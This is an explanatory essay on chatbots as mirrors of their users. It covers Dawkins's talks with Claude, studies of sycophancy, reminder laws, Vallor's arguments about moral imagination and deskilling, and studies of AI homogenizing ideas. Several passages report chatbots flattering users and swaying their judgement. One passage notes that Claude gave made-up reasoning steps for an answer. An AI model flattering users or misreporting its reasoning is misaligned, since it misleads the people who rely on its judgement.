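The best-known recent case is the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. In *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) argued that the longer and harder someone questions a machine without exposing it, the more confident they should be that it is conscious. He called his instance of Anthropic's Claude "Claudia". A passage reproduced in Pharyngula's *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026) describes him telling Claudia one night that restless legs had got him out of bed. The chatbot replied that it was glad, because his sleeplessness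 had brought him back. Dawkins took this as a sign that it valued their friendship. "I totally forget that they are machines," he wrote.

In *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), Dawkins describes testing for sycophancy by asking one new Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst American president and another whether he was the best. Both gave similar, non-committal answers. This shows that a Claude with no history of talking to him didn't adopt the opinion in his question, but not whether one that had talked to him for days would flatter him. Jain and colleagues found that several models become more agreeable once they have information about the user. In the letters that Claudia and a second Claude then exchanged at Dawkins's suggestion, both repeatedly praised him as a teacher. During the exchange, an automated reminder appeared, apparently about the risk that long conversations distort a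 model's judgement. Claudia's next letter discussed it seriously, while Dawkins suggested in a footnote that it was "Perhaps the mothership getting bossy."

Many commentators mocked Dawkins. Häggström, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, objects to the mockery, and whether Claude is conscious is a real question. For the same reason, Dawkins isn't a clear example of someone held by a chatbot despite knowing what it was. He knew that Claude was software but didn't believe that it was only a reflection, so McLuhan could say that he had never recognised himself in the pool.

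In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 801 people read a reply, and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. An AI had in fact written all the replies. People trusted the reply less and thought it worse when they believed it came from an AI, but a sycophantic reply shifted their judgement of the dispute just as much. A warmer, more human style made no difference to that judgement either.

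This result raises doubts about laws such as California's SB 243, which require companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, go further in an opinion paper, arguing that reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They are also concerned that people might confide more in a chatbot when reminded that it is artificial, without the legal protection that covers what they tell a doctor or lawyer (WUWM, 2026). If so, knowing that nobody is there would be part of the attraction. These are arguments rather than trial results, and the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026).

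Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also convey the wrong fact. Narcissus discovered "I am he", not that he was looking at water. The equivalent discovery for a chatbot user would be that its approval is largely their own opinion coming back. Participants in the advice experiments often missed this, and described models that echoed them as "objective" or "fair". The more objective they thought the adviser was, the more a sycophantic reply swayed them. Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching people about sycophancy, which is closer to what McLuhan meant by awareness than the reminders are, though Dawkins's case is a reason not to expect too much from such teaching.

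Story may well be right that people will outgrow false beliefs about chatbots, as they outgrew their trust in faked photographs of fairies. Someone who has caught a chatbot agreeing with two opposite claims has reason to trust its praise less. But people who know that photographs can be faked are still moved by a picture of someone they love, and attachment to a companion chatbot is more like that than like believing in fairies. Developers also keep changing chatbots in response to what users like, so users have to keep adjusting.

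An image can change the person who looks at it even if there is no mind behind it. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, takes this point from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who thought that children form a sense of self partly through their reflection. Denis calls a chatbot an "algorithmic mirror" because it can do something similar in words. For example, a teenager who describes trouble with friends may adopt the chatbot's interpretation as part of who she is. If the interpretation is wrong and the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, her mistaken view of herself can become fixed.

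Denis also notes that a chatbot can raise an objection its user didn't expect, which the pool never did for Narcissus. In the advice experiments, half of the people who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with three quarters of those whose reply had not flattered them.

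## Whether AI trained on the past narrows moral imagination

Vallor's larger fear is that systems built from old data will weaken society's *moral imagination*, the ability to conceive of ways of living and valuing other than those we inherited. Lee considers this the most original part of Vallor's book.

### A mirror that points backward

A language model answers by extending patterns in what people have already written. In her lecture, Vallor compares this to a space telescope, whose mirror collects only light emitted long ago. A model can still surprise people, because developers add some randomness to its choice of words, controlled by a setting called temperature. Raising the temperature makes the model pick unlikely words more often. Vallor replies that the model is still drawing on the same data and only gives "a slightly wilder guess".

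Vallor thinks people relate to time differently from AI trained on the past. She takes the idea of *autofabrication* from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who meant the human task of making oneself by choosing among open futures. A person can abandon a commitment meant to last for life, and an artist can drop the style that made her famous. Carrying on as before is also a choice. Societies make themselves in the same way, and Vallor thinks they urgently need to do so now, because the economic, political and environmental habits they inherited can't continue. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes her asking whether anyone would plan a route up an unfamiliar mountain by looking in a mirror "that is pointing behind you".

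Vallor also expects *moral deskilling* if people hand over moral decisions to AI, meaning that they will reason less well about right and wrong because they practise it less. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the phrase *space of reasons* for the shared activity of giving, hearing and weighing reasons. According to a passage Graeff quotes in *The AI Mirror book review*, machine-learning models can reach solutions in a way that "entirely bypasses this space". Vallor compares thinking to mountain climbing. A catapult could fling a robot onto a summit, but the robot wouldn't have climbed anything, and a person riding on its back would learn nothing about climbing.

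This argument combines three claims: that AI can't produce anything new, that its output drifts toward the typical, and that relying on it weakens people's own moral reasoning. Each needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true without the others.

### Whether AI can produce anything new

Vallor once asked a GPT model what kinds of stories had not yet been written, and its answers were variations on themes that writers had already used. When she asked language models about styles of art that nobody had invented, their answers were "bio-sculpture" and multi-sensory art, which already exist.

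This test is harder than it looks, because describing an unwritten story in detail means starting to write it, and a one-line description makes almost any story sound old. In 1600, "a prince avenges his murdered father" would have described Hamlet, but also an earlier play that London had already seen. Vallor doesn't report asking people the same question, and they would probably recombine what they had read too.

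Mathematics allows a fairer test, because experts can tell whether a result is new. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is a good example from linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits. Suppose a bakery wants the most profitable mix of products but has only so much flour, oven time and staff. Each limit acts as a flat wall of a shape that contains every possible plan, with one dimension for each product. At least one corner is always a best plan, so a standard technique, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the edges.

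The conjecture concerns how many steps it may take to walk between two corners of a shape. Hirsch asked whether *n* − *d* steps are always enough for a shape with *n* walls in *d* dimensions. They are for a cube, which has six walls and three dimensions, since opposite corners are three steps apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that needs slightly more. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial, such as *n*²*d*, always limits the number of steps. If so, the walk would stay reasonably short even for very complicated shapes.

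In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), Gil Kalai recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, which shows that for some shapes the shortest walk between two corners grows faster than any polynomial. It also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which Kalai had tackled in a second collaboration. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the Hirsch disproof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. She sees little practical use for the disproof, because an AI system told her that its smallest shape has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and because real software uses tricks that the conjecture ignores.

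Vallor says AI mirrors "predict only what was already there in the training data." The Hirsch disproof shows this is false in any sense that matters. Earlier writing contained the question and many failed attempts at it, but not the answer. The disproof builds on earlier mathematics, as every human proof does.

She is more careful in her book. According to *AI & relationships*, she grants that models can create new variations on existing data but denies that they can express anything, because they have nothing inside them that needs to come out. The disproof is a "variation" only in a very loose sense, but it doesn't show that a model has something to express.

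We can also infer only a little about new values from new mathematics. The conjecture had an exact meaning and a computer could check its proof, but a proof checker can't assess a proposal to give rivers legal rights. Vallor also thinks that some things become important to people because they choose them, as when she was a bored child and decided to learn to play her mother's guitar. If so, her decision had no correct answer for a machine to find.

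But people change their values by reasoning from principles they already hold, as well as by choosing. Abolitionists did this when they asked how a country that declared all men equal could keep slaves. A system that can find unnoticed consequences in mathematics might also find some in ethics. Learning from past data didn't prevent AI from reaching new mathematics, so that alone can't prevent it from suggesting new values.

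Vallor's better reason for doubt is that a model has nothing at stake in the future. This limits what a model can do alone, but a person who does have something at stake can still take up its suggestion and make it matter.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a different reason for caution, which is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Working out new ways to live is about as open-ended as tasks get, so AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to it. But reviewers can reject a paper for being careless as well as unoriginal. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly.

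### Whether AI output drifts toward the typical

A system that sometimes produces something new could still give most people much the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this by sending 100 open-ended requests to a range of language models and collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and used these to score the answers' similarity, with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8.

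Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected did so two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but neither team compared the models with people.

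One result from Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't depend on similarity scores. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. A minority compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Users can therefore often get a different metaphor, but they have to think to ask for one.

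How AI affects people's own ideas matters more for moral imagination. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, adapt or ignore. A third group came up with their own metaphors and then got AI help only with the explanation. The table shows how closely each metaphor resembled the average of the others written under the same conditions, so a higher number means less variety.

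| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI helped explain the writer's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

People's metaphors became more alike when AI supplied ideas, but not detectably so when AI only helped explain them. The explanations did become more similar in style. Readers who didn't know which writers had used AI rated metaphors as more apt and better explained when the writer had received ideas from AI. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept help that made the group's ideas less varied.

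Dong and Yakura then had three language models imitate the writers. Every set of model-written metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the one written with AI ideas. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a point. One model's metaphors became more varied still at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was gibberish. This fits Vallor's remark about wilder guesses better than the Hirsch disproof does, although the models weren't the strongest available and the task was very short.

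It is much harder to tell whether chatbots have made culture as a whole more uniform. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an apparent rise in sameness among conservative Reddit users after late 2022. The rise came mostly from changes in comment length and disappeared once they controlled for length. This problem mainly affects comparisons over time or between texts of unequal length, so it matters less for an experiment that compares short metaphors in a fixed format.

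The evidence supports Vallor best where AI supplies the first idea. If every member of a town council starts with the same chatbot's list of housing policies, the council may never discuss a policy that isn't on the list. This is an extrapolation from metaphors for a messy room to moral convictions, which people may hold more firmly.

### Whether reliance weakens moral reasoning

There is very little direct evidence of moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, but only 21 were specifically about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. A proper test of Vallor's claim would follow people who had handed moral decisions to AI for months and then measure how well they reasoned without it.

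The closest experiment, in *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), lasted a single session. People wrote an essay on a public question, such as whether cities should ban private cars from their centres. The researchers told one group to adopt AI text with minimal changes, had a second write down their own position before consulting the AI, and gave a third no AI. Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote another essay without help. Among the 659 people in the main analysis, those who had adopted AI text reasoned slightly worse than the group without AI, by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, while those who had first written down their own position did no worse than that group.

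This is roughly what the mountain-climbing comparison predicts, but the other two groups had just practised making an argument and the copying group hadn't. The gap may therefore reflect a lack of recent practice more than a loss of skill. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have found lasting deskilling, and they describe their instruction to copy as an extreme case. The essays involved values, but the raters scored reasoning in general.

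Studies of moral judgement mostly show how AI affects people while they are using it or soon afterwards. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) concludes that people's moral judgements can shift when an AI explains its own judgements, partly because the explanations make it seem unbiased. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets temporarily changed some of their moral judgements after advice from a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot were more inclined to justify their judgements with numbers, which hints at a narrower range of reasons, but the analysis covered only 101 written explanations.

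*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. People in groups with a supportive AI teammate scored 0.86 on a measure of how well they backed their claims with reasons, compared with 0.76 in groups without AI. An AI that argued against the group made no difference. Like the evidence of influence, this doesn't show how people would reason after months of such help.

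### Whether a model can give reasons

Vallor's worry about deskilling depends on the assumption that AI can't join people in the space of reasons. The philosopher Robert Hudson disagrees in *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror*, a 2025 review. Sellars said that taking part in that space requires "justifying and being able to justify what one says", and Hudson thinks this sounds like something language models can do. He also cites the therapist program ELIZA and asks what more is needed than the experience of being heard and understood. ELIZA is a poor example, because it could make people feel understood without justifying anything.

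Vallor answers the stronger part of this objection by arguing that a model's stated reasons aren't the ones that produced its answer, as when Claude said it had carried the one when it hadn't. She says a model makes up plausible steps the same way it made up the answer.

But people can also be wrong about why they reached a conclusion, and a justification can be good even if they came up with it after the conclusion. A reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. If a chatbot produces the objection that a housing policy will push out the tenants it is meant to protect, the council can weigh that objection however the chatbot produced it, though the chatbot can't be held accountable for the decision.

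Vallor's argument is stronger against systems that give no reasons. American courts have used software to guide bail and sentencing, and a defendant who is given only a risk score has no reasoning to dispute. Hudson quotes her warning that opaque systems offer those in power "a virtually bulletproof accountability shield".

### AI that asks questions

In her lecture, Vallor complains that language models rarely reply with "why don't you tell me?" unless someone instructs them to. Developers could adjust a model to ask questions or to point out approaches its user hadn't considered. She doubts that most companies will, because they are selling a way to avoid the effort of thinking. According to *AI & relationships*, she wants developers to ask which kinds of thinking a system replaces and whether people should keep them. She also wants organisations, it says, to ask how a tool could give people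 more room to reason.

Vallor also wants technology to serve care. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she suggests using AI for environmental clean-up, infrastructure repair and tax forms, which would leave people more energy for teaching, art and each other. She asks what would happen if tax relief for wealthy companies depended on their contribution to health, sustainability and social trust.

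Lee finds these recommendations sincere but says they sometimes lack the institutional and design detail needed to carry them out. Stanford Social Innovation Review also says Vallor offers few concrete steps, though it notes that she apologizes for not writing a book about governing AI. The complaint is fair, because someone would have to define social trust, measure each company's effect on it and settle disputes about the results, and Vallor doesn't say who.

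The design half of the gap is easier to fill. In the essay experiment, Liu and colleagues hid the AI until participants had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. Participants then had to record at least one disagreement with the AI and judge which side was better supported. A school could adopt this procedure under the current economic system. A company selling chatbots has less reason to, since its customers may prefer a tool that gives the answer first.
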